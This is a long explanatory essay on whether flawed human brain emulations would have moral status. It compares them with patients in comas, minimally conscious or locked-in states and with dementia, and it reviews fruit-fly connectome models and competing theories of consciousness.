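# Disorders of consciousness, dementia and brain damage as guides to the moral status of imperfect brain emulations

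## Imperfect brain emulations and the clinical conditions they resemble

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of a particular brain: its cells, their connections, and the way activity passes between them. Nobody has built one of a human or any other mammal. Philosophers and neuroscientists discuss the prospect partly because a working emulation of a person might itself be someone, with experiences and interests that other people could harm. The first human emulations, if anyone builds them, will probably be faulty, with some of the original brain's abilities missing and others altered. People with severe brain injury, near-total paralysis, dementia or damage to one region of the brain are in a somewhat similar position, and several writers have used these cases to reason about what people would owe a faulty emulation.

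### Making an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides brain emulation into recording, mapping and modelling. To record a living brain, researchers insert electrodes, or use indicators that make active neurons fluoresce, and log which cells fire and when. Mapping is done after death and destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one under an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron's branches from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of the neurons and of the synapses, the junctions through which one neuron acts on another.

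A connectome alone is not enough to run an emulation. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that it doesn't give the exact strength of each synapse, its delay, or the electrical properties of the cells. Modellers have to supply these parameters by fitting the model to recordings, or by estimating them where they have no recordings. The computer then calculates the new state of every neuron at each small step of simulated time. Finally, the emulation needs a robotic or virtual body, with a system that turns light and touch into activity in the right sensory neurons, and activity in the motor neurons into movement or speech.

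An early human emulation would contain estimates throughout, and they would matter a great deal. No method has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult. No one can yet reliably infer how a neuron behaves from its structure either.

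An imperfect emulation would still differ in kind from a simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues take both terms from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their causes, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if a user mentions a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, the diary model can complain about a bad back because the diary contained such complaints, whereas an emulation would complain because a model of the writer's own pain pathways was active. Comparing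 a model with brain-damaged patients therefore makes sense only if it reproduces the causes of what a person says, not just the words.

### Where a model can fall short

Zanichelli and colleagues use seven scales to measure how closely a model follows the brain. They also define a "minimal brain emulation", a model that meets the minimum requirements to count as an emulation. The last column of the table follows the wording of the web edition, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

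| Scale | Low end | High end | What a minimal emulation needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial connections | Complete wiring with verified synapses | An accurate connectome |
| Share of neurons | A small circuit | Nearly the whole body's | Nearly the whole brain's |
| Cell types | One type of neuron | Many types, perhaps including non-neuronal cells | Some diversity |
| Plasticity (change in connections over time) | None | Growth and pruning of connections | No requirement |
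| Neuronal detail | Units without spikes | Neurons with many separate compartments | Point neurons, which treat the cell as a single spot |
| Neuromodulation (chemicals such as dopamine that alter how neurons respond) | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | No requirement |
| Time resolution | No time at all | Microseconds or faster | The pace of neuronal spikes |

Two of the seven scales have no requirement. A model of a human brain could therefore qualify as an emulation even if its connections never changed, in which case it would probably form no lasting new memories. The threshold for a "whole" brain is also loose. It is 90 percent of neurons in the report and 95 percent in the web edition. At 90 percent, a human emulation could lack 8.6 billion neurons. That loss might do little if it were spread evenly, but the entire cerebral cortex has only about 16 billion neurons,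 so a concentrated loss could remove about half of it. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that meeting the minimum does not show whether an emulation is faithful.

For moral purposes, it helps to sort the failures by their effect on the emulated mind. A function may be missing or distorted, or it may work normally in a model that has lost its input or output.

Functions can go missing because modellers leave out the parts or processes that support them, as with the frozen connections above, or because of accidental errors. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025), who work at a foundation devoted to moving minds onto other hardware, note that reconstruction software overlooks some synapses. If synapses store memories, those errors could erase or corrupt memories, and the emulated person would seem to have retrograde amnesia,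 the loss of memories from before an injury.

Distortion is more likely where modellers had to guess, for example at the strength of a synapse or the effect of a chemical signal. Coarse arithmetic can also cause it. Linssen and Koene observe that halving the time step typically doubles the computation and that storing each synapse in 8 bits instead of 64 saves a great deal of hardware, so modellers have an incentive to use coarser models. They add that effects too subtle to notice individually could be large in combination. An error in a general setting would affect every neuron at once, so it would resemble a drug or a fever more than a stroke.

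An emulated brain might run well but be cut off from the world because its senses don't work or its motor neurons have no route to a voice. To an observer who watched only its behaviour, it would look the same as an emulation in which nothing worked.

### The fruit fly models

The existing models closest to a whole-brain emulation are of insects, and they show all of these faults. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulates an adult fruit fly's brain from its connectome, which has 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Every neuron follows the same rules. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts, rises with input from excitatory neurons, falls with input from inhibitory neurons, and drifts back to rest without input. At −45 millivolts the neuron fires, its voltage resets, and the signal reaches the neurons downstream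 1.8 milliseconds later. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses times 0.275 millivolts, with a negative sign if the neuron sending the signal is inhibitory. The team tuned only the 0.275 figure.

When the team stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons in the fly brain model, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ, fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in one run out of a hundred, so the response depended on the fly's actual wiring. Of the 164 predictions they could check against experiments on real flies, 91 percent were correct.

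The model still has large omissions. It has no body, no gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), no long-range chemical signalling and no internal states such as hunger. It distinguishes only excitatory from inhibitory neurons, so on a strict reading of the cell-type scale it falls short of a minimal emulation. It also treats neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine as simply excitatory, which misrepresents them rather than leaving them out.

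Simplifying a brain model can make it behave wrongly. Exciting a cell type called Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis, but has no effect in the model. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third that drives feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspect that in the living fly, Phantom works by stopping the second neuron from inhibiting the third. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so the second neuron isn't inhibiting the third to begin with.

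In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, joined this brain model to a virtual body. Andregg (2026) announced the result in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* and credited the fly with 91 percent "behavior accuracy". The figure matches the score of Shiu and colleagues' 164 predictions, 106 of which concerned only whether exciting a given cell type would lift the proboscis. It does not measure how a fly behaves in an environment.

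Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, is more modest. The simulated brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, the brain model updates, and a handful of output neurons set steering, speed, grooming and feeding, whereas a real fly has over a thousand neurons that carry commands down from the brain. Separate controllers, trained to imitate walking flies, then move the legs. The team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. Visual signals enter the brain model but barely affect the body's behavior, and Eon Systems concedes that internal state, plasticity, learning and hormonal change are largely missing.

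Lifelike movement is weak evidence about what is going on inside a model, and it is unclear how much of the walking comes from the fly's brain. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment in which Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected the wiring of a nematode worm, about 300 neurons, to a virtual fly body. A network between the two learned by trial and error to move the legs, and the body walked realistically. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that any random network might also produce a walking fly in Eon's set-up. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and is now head of engineering at Eon, conceded that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy".

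*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps the wiring of a male fly's central nervous system. The map covers over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which earlier whole-brain models left out. Within days of its publication, hobbyists had connected it to video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes one project in which each frame of the shooting game Doom stimulates sensory neurons, neural activity drives the controls, and damage to the player triggers two dopamine cells as reinforcement.

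Mineault examined the demonstrations, which had disturbed some onlookers, and found that most of those with available source code lack a full loop from sensation to movement. The one that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber had overlearned a single track and made little use of what was on the screen. Others put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, which makes the connectome irrelevant. Mineault concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious. The first conclusion follows from how the demonstrations work, but the second also depends on a view about what consciousness requires.

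None of these models is anything like an injured person. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Success with flies would not carry over easily to humans, because wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and largely fixes function, while much more depends on learning in the mammalian cortex. An emulation would have to capture what a particular person had learned to be that person, or a damaged version of them, and the fly models barely include learning. There is also very little data from which to build a human model. The largest human sample mapped down to the synapse is about one cubic millimetre, 0.00007 percent of a brain, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Muir (2026), in *How far are we from human brain simulation*, written for the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre, suggests that human emulation might come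 within the lifetime of people now living.

### The patients, and the moral terms

Neurologists describe disorders of consciousness by two features, arousal (being awake) and awareness. A patient in a coma has neither, according to the palliative-care specialist Hawkins (2026) in *Can she hear me?*. In unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, formerly called the vegetative state, patients open their eyes and have sleep-wake cycles but show no behavioural sign of awareness. Patients in a minimally conscious state are awake and show limited signs of awareness, from following an object with their eyes to obeying a command, which often come and go. Some patients do not respond to commands at the bedside, but brain imaging or EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, detects a response. Neurologists call this cognitive motor dissociation.

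Patients with locked-in syndrome are aware but almost completely paralysed, usually after a brainstem stroke, so the syndrome is not a disorder of consciousness. They may communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes. Dementia is a lasting and usually progressive decline in memory, reasoning or other mental abilities that is severe enough to interfere with daily life. Its most common cause is Alzheimer's disease. Focal brain damage is injury to one part of the brain, for example from a stroke, tumour or surgery. It can remove or alter a single ability, such as speaking or recognising faces, and leave others largely intact.

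Some of these conditions match a type of faulty emulation fairly well. An emulation that thinks but has no working output would be in a position like locked-in syndrome. One with frozen connections would resemble a patient who cannot form new memories because of focal brain damage. Dementia involves both missing and distorted functions, and it progresses over time, which a faulty emulation need not do. Unresponsive wakefulness is harder to place because it is diagnosed from behaviour, so a patient may be aware but unable to show it. The same uncertainty would apply to a silent emulation.

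What people would owe such an emulation depends on its moral status. Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake and can therefore be wronged. A window has no moral status, so someone who smashes a neighbour's window wrongs only the neighbour.

Two other properties are the usual grounds for claiming moral status. Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the subject. Hawkins treats the "awareness" of medical definitions as another name for subjective experience, though doctors at the bedside can only observe responses. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A being that saw colours but never enjoyed or minded anything would be conscious without being sentient. The programmer of the Doom project calls its dopamine signal "reinforcement", which describes the signal's function. Neither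 that label nor the wiring shows whether the model is sentient, so that something in it feels bad when the player takes damage.

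## The argument from patients to emulations

The likeness between patients and faulty emulations can support an argument about moral status:

1. Patients with a certain deficit have moral status.
2. They have it because of some property they retain despite the deficit.
3. An emulation with the matching deficit retains that property too.
4. So the emulation has moral status.

Suppose an infection has destroyed a man's hippocampus, a brain structure that lays down new memories. He can't say what he ate for breakfast, but burns hurt him and music pleases him. Nobody thinks his forgetting makes it acceptable to burn him. If burning him is wrong because he can feel pain and pleasure, and an emulation with frozen connections can feel them too, then hurting the emulation would also wrong it.

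The conclusion follows from the premises, and few people would dispute the premise about patients. But philosophers disagree about which retained property gives patients their moral status. If it is membership of the human species, the argument fails, because software belongs to no species. If it is consciousness or sentience, the argument depends on whether the emulation retains it.

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) makes an argument of similar form. If two beings differ in moral status, some relevant difference must account for it, and some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any relevant way. The argument leaves open which differences are relevant, so people can apply it with their own view of what matters. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status, so a being's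 physical make-up matters only through its effect on those properties. The argument from patients requires less similarity to healthy humans, because the emulation has to match only an impaired human. But it also requires that the emulation's impairments not go beyond the patient's.

The four numbered steps are the strong version of the argument, and its conclusion is that the emulation has moral status. The conclusion of the weak version is only that a missing function does not show that a mind is absent, since patients have lost the same function and kept their minds. This removes one reason for dismissing an emulation, but gives no reason to think that the emulation has a mind.

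### Sandberg's rule for doubtful cases

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes that researchers who can't tell whether their software has a mind should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it correspondingly (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). For virtual animals, he proposes a principle of analogy: people should judge the treatment of an emulated animal as they would judge the same treatment of the real one. If it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's simulated tail. He told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that researchers might give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave pain systems out of the model.

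The rule is easiest to defend for an accurate emulation. *Can software suffer?* (2014) quotes Sandberg's view that such a model has all the relevant functions at some level of description, and that the higher functions depend on them. If a mind is among those higher functions, copying the functions it depends on would copy the mind too. A faulty emulation lacks some of the relevant functions. Sandberg expected this, and warned Live Science that flawed early scans could produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had already compared the first conscious machines to cognitively impaired infants, according to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*.

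Sandberg told Ars Technica, in *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, that his presumption holds only "absent countervailing evidence", such as internal electrical activity that looks unlike the real animal's. He said activity resembling an epileptic seizure might also suggest that the emulation is not conscious, though he found that case more worrying. This exception matters a great deal for a degraded emulation, because its activity will almost certainly differ from the original's, and Sandberg does not say how large a difference would defeat the presumption. Many stroke patients also have abnormal brain activity, and doctors do not conclude from this alone that they are unconscious.

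The rule is also about conduct. It requires researchers to assume only that the emulation *could* have the original's mental properties. Someone could follow it while thinking that the emulation probably has no mind, so it does not establish the strong version. Caution can also go too far. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) warns that attributing moral status to machines too freely risks devaluing human moral experience.

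### Behaviour as an indicator light

Farah (2008), discussing brain-damaged patients and animals in *Neuroethics and the Problem of Other Minds*, explains why a missing function can be such poor evidence. People usually work out what others feel by analogy with themselves. A woman who stubs her toe feels pain and says "ouch", so when Joe stubs his toe and says "ouch", she infers that he is in pain. But Joe may be acting, and a person in agony may be unable to make a sound. Farah compares behaviour to an indicator light. Someone can disconnect the light, or turn it on by other means, without changing what it is supposed to indicate.

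Locked-in syndrome removes outward signs of awareness because the injury cuts the brain's outgoing motor connections. According to Farah, patients typically come out of a coma to find that staff are treating them as vegetative, and may spend months or years trying to signal that they are aware. In 1994 a task force of medical societies acknowledged that such mistakes were possible but thought them too rare to undermine a careful diagnosis. Farah objects that doctors had no agreed way of finding out how rare they were. More recent figures support her objection. *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026) reports that brain imaging and EEG can reveal covert responses to commands in up to 14 to 25 percent of patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, though a negative result does not rule out awareness.

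Farah argues that brain activity is better evidence than behaviour because it is more closely linked to the mind. Pain usually causes people to say "ouch", but someone can be in pain without saying it. Most current theories, however, do not treat pain and brain states as cause and effect. Identity theorists hold that a mental state is a brain state. Functionalists hold that what makes a state pain is its role between the body's inputs and outputs. Others hold that mental states supervene on brain states, meaning that two people could not differ mentally without differing physically. On all these views, anyone whose brain is in the same state as the brain of someone in pain is also in pain.

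That necessary link is to the brain state itself, and a scan shows only part of that state. Farah's example is the anterior cingulate cortex, a region tied to how distressing a pain is. Patients on morphine often say that they still feel the pain but mind it less, and the drug's effect on pain is mainly in this region. But the region also becomes active when people empathise intensely with someone else's pain. Farah concedes that the activation a scanner measures may not reflect the relevant neural activity and could sometimes mislead. A scan, like speech, is therefore only an indicator of the mental state, though it is less easily disconnected from that state than speech is.

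Engineers could easily read the state of every simulated neuron in an emulation at every step. Interpreting the readings would be much harder, because the theories that agree about Joe disagree about software. If pain is identical with a type of activity in living neurons, an emulation has no pain, but if pain is a functional role, a good enough emulation has it. If mental states merely supervene on physical ones, that alone doesn't settle whether an emulation has pain, because a computer is physically so unlike a brain.

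Farah faces a milder form of this difficulty with animals. She supposes that minds become less alike as brains become less alike, but says that nobody knows how quickly, or which similarities count. She can point out that bats, like humans, have an anterior cingulate cortex, whereas people disagree about whether an emulation's simulated cingulate cortex is even the same sort of thing.

### Living tissue and computer chips

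A patient's brain tissue supported consciousness before the injury, so nobody doubts that such tissue can. But several theories imply that a computer running an emulation would have no experiences, however accurate the model.

The best developed of these theories is integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed. It equates an experience with a physical system's cause-effect structure, the ways its parts constrain one another. Φ (phi) measures how much information the parts generate together beyond what they generate separately. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes three systems that compute the same function and go through the same overall sequence of states, but have different causal structures and different values of Φ. On this theory, two systems could therefore behave identically but differ in consciousness.

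According to Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch conclude from the theory that a conventional computer would not be conscious even while running a flawless simulation of a human brain. The reason given in *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) is that, considered as a set of causes, the computer would probably divide into many parts without meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran.

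A defender of integrated information theory can reply that an emulation's software only describes the brain's internal causal dynamics and does not implement them. On this view, one simulated neuron does not act on another as living neurons do, because the processor reads a number from memory, calculates, and writes another number.

The theory does not require living cells. *What we are is more than what we do* allows that a silicon brain would be conscious if its causal structure were very similar to that of a natural brain, and *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) mentions neuromorphic computers, whose physical parts resemble neurons, as candidates. It follows that the same emulation might have a mind on one machine and none on another, a problem that does not arise for patients because they keep the same brain wherever they are moved.

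*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that consciousness depends on a boundary that a system actively maintains between itself and its surroundings. A patient in a coma still maintains one, because the body goes on repairing and regulating itself. An emulation of the patient would not, because a computer has only the boundaries that people draw around it.

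The philosopher Ned Block defends the biological theory of consciousness, which attributes experience to the particular machinery of neurons. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, sets out one of Block's main arguments. Experimenters briefly show people three rows of four letters. If the experimenters then point to any one row, people can name three or four of its letters, but without a pointer they can name only three or four in all. People seem to have seen all twelve letters, so Block concludes that they experience more than they can access and report. If so, consciousness can't simply be availability for report. But the result counts against only some functional theories, because experience might depend on a functional property of vision that operates before report. Mandelbaum does not claim that the biological theory is true, and calls it "extremely underspecified".

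One functionalist reply is that the basic claims of two leading theories of consciousness do not mention neurons. On the higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when the subject has a thought about it. On the global workspace theory, a state is conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as reasoning and speech. Mandelbaum accepts that a machine could in principle meet either condition.

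*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) lists a further argument, from gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job. The person would think and talk as before, so if experience faded, it would do so while thought stayed the same, which is implausible. The argument supports consciousness in a silicon brain better than in a program. Physical replacements could preserve the causal links between neurons, and defenders of integrated information theory accept that a brain built from them could be conscious. The argument also assumes that each replacement works as well as the neuron did, which is not true of a faulty emulation.

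*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) criticises integrated information theory more directly. The theory is supposed to consider a system from its own perspective, yet its defenders begin by classifying the system as a digital computer and then examine the hardware. If they began from the simulation's own states and transitions, they might find the required organisation at that coarser level. Even then, under the theory's exclusion axiom, only the system with the most integrated information among several overlapping ones can be conscious, so the outcome depends on whether that axiom is right. The paper also argues that anyone who thinks the material matters should identify what it contributes to consciousness.

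The strong version fails as a proof because these disputes are unresolved. Kent (2019) observes in *Replication Ethics* that it does not follow that an emulation is conscious unless one already holds a functionalist view. The weak version is unaffected, because if only living tissue can be conscious, even a perfect emulation has no mind, and a faulty one's missing memory or voice is irrelevant.

### Missing parts and errors throughout

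Even on a functionalist view, a degraded emulation may not closely resemble a patient. A stroke or surgery destroys or removes part of a brain, and the remaining tissue once worked as part of a normal brain, whereas an error in a model can affect every part of it.

Mandelbaum's main example is neuromodulation by chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine. In the nematode worm, every neuron and synapse is subject to it. Neuromodulators can switch a whole circuit on or off or change its rhythm. A wiring diagram records none of this. Mandelbaum quotes connectome researchers who acknowledge that drugs can rapidly bring on sleep, excitement or hallucinations, probably without changing the connectome.

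Under general anaesthesia, a person is unconscious even though their neurons are alive and their wiring is intact. An emulation with a perfect connectome but one wrong setting applied throughout might be in a similar state for as long as it ran. It might equally be in something like a hallucination, which is conscious and can be frightening. A pervasive error therefore does not guarantee that an emulation has no experiences, but it does weaken the inference from patients with a single lesion.

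Neuromodulation also affects the property that the strong version of the argument most needs, the capacity to feel. Doctors alter patients' moods with drugs that act on neuromodulators, so a model that handles these chemicals badly is likely to get emotions and motives wrong. The man without a hippocampus still has feelings. An emulation with frozen connections would share his amnesia, but it could also lack neuromodulation and still meet the minimum for an emulation. It might then feel no pain, or feel it abnormally, and we could not tell which from its amnesia.

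Functionalists could answer that the functions that matter lie below the level of whole neurons, in their chemistry. Mandelbaum calls this subneural functionalism and thinks it may be their best response. But if they are right, a model that treats each neuron as a single point leaves out the functions that make a state conscious. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* makes the related point that complex, integrated functions such as consciousness place more constraints on what can realise them, including at fine levels of detail, than functions that divide into simpler independent ones. A functionalist therefore has to ask how detailed an emulation is before concluding that it retains what the patient retains. Mandelbaum thinks his case justifies serious scepticism but is not a knock-down argument.

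An emulation with no output is only partly like a locked-in patient, who can usually still see and hear and whose brain still receives signals from the rest of the body. An emulation with no body would lack these senses and signals unless engineers simulated them. Mandelbaum thinks this is a small obstacle, because anyone able to copy a brain could also supply it with inputs and outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether a generic body would be enough. Learned abilities may depend on the details of the original body, although an emulation whose connections could change might adapt to a new one.

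Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation that is faulty throughout. A company scans the brains of thousands of volunteers and uses the averages to set many of the parameters of a single model, Emma. At first Emma's processing is so incoherent that it would be a stretch to credit her with beliefs or desires. It is unclear whether she can be conscious, though the similarity of her architecture to a human brain suggests that she can. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, she is in a state like dreaming or psychosis, plausibly with a broken stream of sensations and emotions. Coherent thought takes roughly another million years. For much of this time her states are well outside the normal human range, so neuroscientists might be unable to tell whether she is suffering.

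No clinical condition matches Emma's early state, because even a badly injured patient's brain grew as one brain, while hers began as an average of many. The strong version of the argument needs patients with the same deficit, so it doesn't apply to her. The weak version still has some force. A person with delirium may be incoherent and terrified at the same time, so Emma's incoherence alone would not show that she felt nothing.

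### Nobody to ask

Doctors can interpret a silent patient's brain activity partly by comparing it with that of healthy volunteers, who say what they are feeling or follow instructions to imagine something while being scanned. Farah acknowledges that her approach relies on accepting other people's reports of their experience. Applying those reports to a patient is reasonable when the volunteer and the patient have the same kind of brain, but there is no group of emulations whose experiences are already beyond dispute to compare others with.

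Sandberg told Live Science that answering the question may require building a human emulation and asking it whether it is conscious and in pain. But an accurate emulation of a woman who believed she was conscious would say that it was conscious, because its simulated neurons would produce the same words as hers. A functionalist would take its answer as seriously as the woman's. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires living neurons, or a certain physical structure, would expect the same answer from an emulation that felt nothing. The answer therefore gives neither side a reason to change its mind.

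Emulations' reports could be more informative to people who already accept that emulations can be conscious. If a talking emulation reliably reported pain when a particular circuit was active, these people would have reason to worry that a mute copy with the same activity was also in pain. This would apply the clinical method to emulations. It would work best between copies of one model with known differences, and poorly for an emulation like early Emma, whose faults no talking emulation shares.

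An emulation that gives no reports may still have the property that matters, but we cannot check in the usual way. The strong version's claim that the property remains therefore has to rest on a theory of consciousness.

### How far the weak version reaches

The weak version covers only functions that people can lose without losing consciousness, such as speech, movement and the ability to form new memories. Other gaps can be evidence that an experience is absent. Farah describes a study in which researchers applied painful stimulation to 15 patients in a persistent vegetative state. The patients' brains responded in the midbrain, the thalamus and the primary sensory cortex, as healthy brains do, but not in higher areas such as the anterior cingulate cortex. If an emulation showed the same pattern, that would be some evidence that it was not suffering, unless the modellers had built the cingulate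 cortex badly.

The weak version also requires some independent reason to think that a mind may be present. A pocket calculator has no childhood memories either, but that gives us no reason to think it has a mind with amnesia. An emulation is a more serious candidate because it resembles a conscious brain, though how much weight the resemblance deserves is a matter of judgement. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to be at least 50 percent confident that Emma is conscious and has moral interests. On current evidence, they think it unreasonable to be less than 1 percent confident that her interests are at least comparable to an ordinary human's. A convinced defender of integrated information theory would probably give much lower figures for an emulation on a conventional computer. Whatever the starting figure, the weak version implies that no one should lower it merely because the emulation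 cannot speak or remember.

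## Reduced consciousness and the minimally conscious state

Some patients with severe brain injury respond to the people around them, but only slightly and some of the time. A woman may follow her daughter's face with her eyes in the morning and stare past her in the afternoon. A faulty emulation might respond just as unreliably. Doctors use criteria, a bedside scale and a measure of brain activity to recognise awareness in such patients, but all three would be difficult to use on an emulation.

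### The criteria and the scale

*The minimally conscious state* (Giacino, Ashwal and colleagues, 2002) gave neurologists their first agreed criteria for the condition, which it defined as severely altered consciousness with minimal but definite behavioural evidence of awareness of oneself or one's surroundings. A patient qualifies by following a simple command, answering yes or no (even wrongly), speaking intelligibly, or doing something purposeful, such as reaching for an object. The behaviour may come and go, but examiners must see it repeatedly, or for long enough to rule out a reflex. Patients have emerged from the state when they can communicate reliably or use objects for their proper purpose.

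The standard tool for applying these criteria is the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, an examination with six subscales and a maximum of 23 points. The table gives the cut-offs used in *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state* (Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues, 2009).

| Subscale | Highest score in unresponsive wakefulness | Scores that show minimal consciousness | Score that shows emergence |
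|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory | 2 | 3–4: moves on command | |
| Visual | 1 | 2–5: fixes on, follows, reaches for or recognises objects | |
| Motor | 2 | 3–5: locates a painful stimulus, handles objects, makes habitual movements | 6: uses objects properly |
| Mouth and speech | 2 | 3: says intelligible words | |
| Communication | 0 | 1: answers unreliably | 2: answers reliably |
| Arousal | 2 | | |

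One qualifying score on any subscale is enough for a diagnosis of minimal consciousness, so the total matters little. A patient can score nine points and still count as unresponsive if she stays within the limit on every subscale, while a patient who opens her eyes unprompted (two points) and follows a mirror with them (three points) is minimally conscious with a total of five.

Clinicians also divide the minimally conscious state into "minus" and "plus". *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson et al., 2024) classes patients as "plus" if they follow commands or speak intelligibly, and as "minus" if they do neither but show other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The distinction is therefore mainly about language. A patient whose injury has destroyed her ability to understand speech may be classed as "minus" however much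 else she is aware of.

### Errors at the bedside

Schnakers and colleagues studied 103 patients in Belgium. The hospital staff first tried to agree on a diagnosis from their daily observations, and then a researcher examined each patient once with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. Of the 44 patients whom the staff considered vegetative, 18 (41 percent) showed signs of awareness. The rate was 48 percent among long-term patients and 27 percent among those with recent injuries. In eight of the 18, the only sign was that they fixed their eyes on something or followed it. The staff disagreed about another 18 patients, and 16 of them showed signs of awareness when examined with the scale.

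Studies from the 1990s had put the error rate at 37 to 43 percent, so the 2002 criteria had apparently made little difference to practice. The Belgian researchers knew the staff's diagnosis before they examined each patient, which may have made them readier to see signs of awareness and so raised their figure. The scale limits this bias because it counts a response only if the patient repeats it. For commands, the patient must respond correctly on three out of four attempts. On the other hand, a single examination will miss awareness in patients who are less responsive that day, which lowers the figure.

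Minimally conscious patients often have days when they respond poorly, because their arousal rises and falls and their responses often fade when an examiner repeats a stimulus. Rohaut, Eliseyev and Claassen (2019), in *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients*, list sedatives and delirium as further causes. Delirium affects about 30 percent of intensive-care patients, and its quiet form is easy to overlook. They recommend several examinations before drawing any conclusion, although one can take 45 minutes. Even then, the examiner has to decide whether a movement was deliberate. *Questioning the dichotomy between vegetative state and minimally conscious state* (2014) mainly objects that the boundary between the two states depends on how an evaluator interprets ambiguous movements, and that doctors diagnose the vegetative state only from the absence of signs of awareness.

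Engineers testing an emulation could avoid some of these problems by saving its state before a test and restoring it afterwards, so that it never grew tired or used to the stimulus. However, running the same saved state again might only produce the same response, so they would need to test it from many starting points. They would still have to judge whether a movement was deliberate, which might be harder for them than for a doctor because nobody knows what the reflexes of a faulty emulation would look like.

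### What "minimal" measures

In the 2002 definition, "minimal" describes the evidence of awareness, not how much the patient experiences. A patient whose injury spared her thinking but left her with only slight control of her eyes would give minimal evidence while being fully aware. Another patient with the same diagnosis might have only brief, vague sensations.

There is reason to suspect that the experience is often reduced as well. According to *Beside Resting-State EEG in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Patients* (2026), unresponsive wakefulness and the minimally conscious state involve damage to largely the same structures: the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain), the long nerve fibres, and the frontal and parietal cortex. The damage is more severe and widespread in unresponsive patients, while minimally conscious patients keep part of this network working. Many doctors therefore speak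 of levels of consciousness, with coma at the bottom and ordinary wakefulness at the top.

In *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), the philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen doubt that people can be ranked by how conscious they are, as they can by height or blood pressure. If being conscious means having a point of view, it is hard to see how one person could have more of a point of view than another. They argue that the character of a person's overall state varies along several dimensions instead. One is the range of contents that can enter experience, which might include whole scenes or only simple features such as colour and movement. Another is how far the person can use those contents to reason, remember, speak or act.

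The dimensions of consciousness can vary independently. A dreamer may see vivid, detailed scenes but reason badly and control almost nothing. A lightly sedated patient may notice little and still answer a question sensibly. It would be arbitrary to call either of them more conscious than the other. Hawkins similarly denies that consciousness in patients is purely binary, and distinguishes pain, emotion, communication and reasoning within it.

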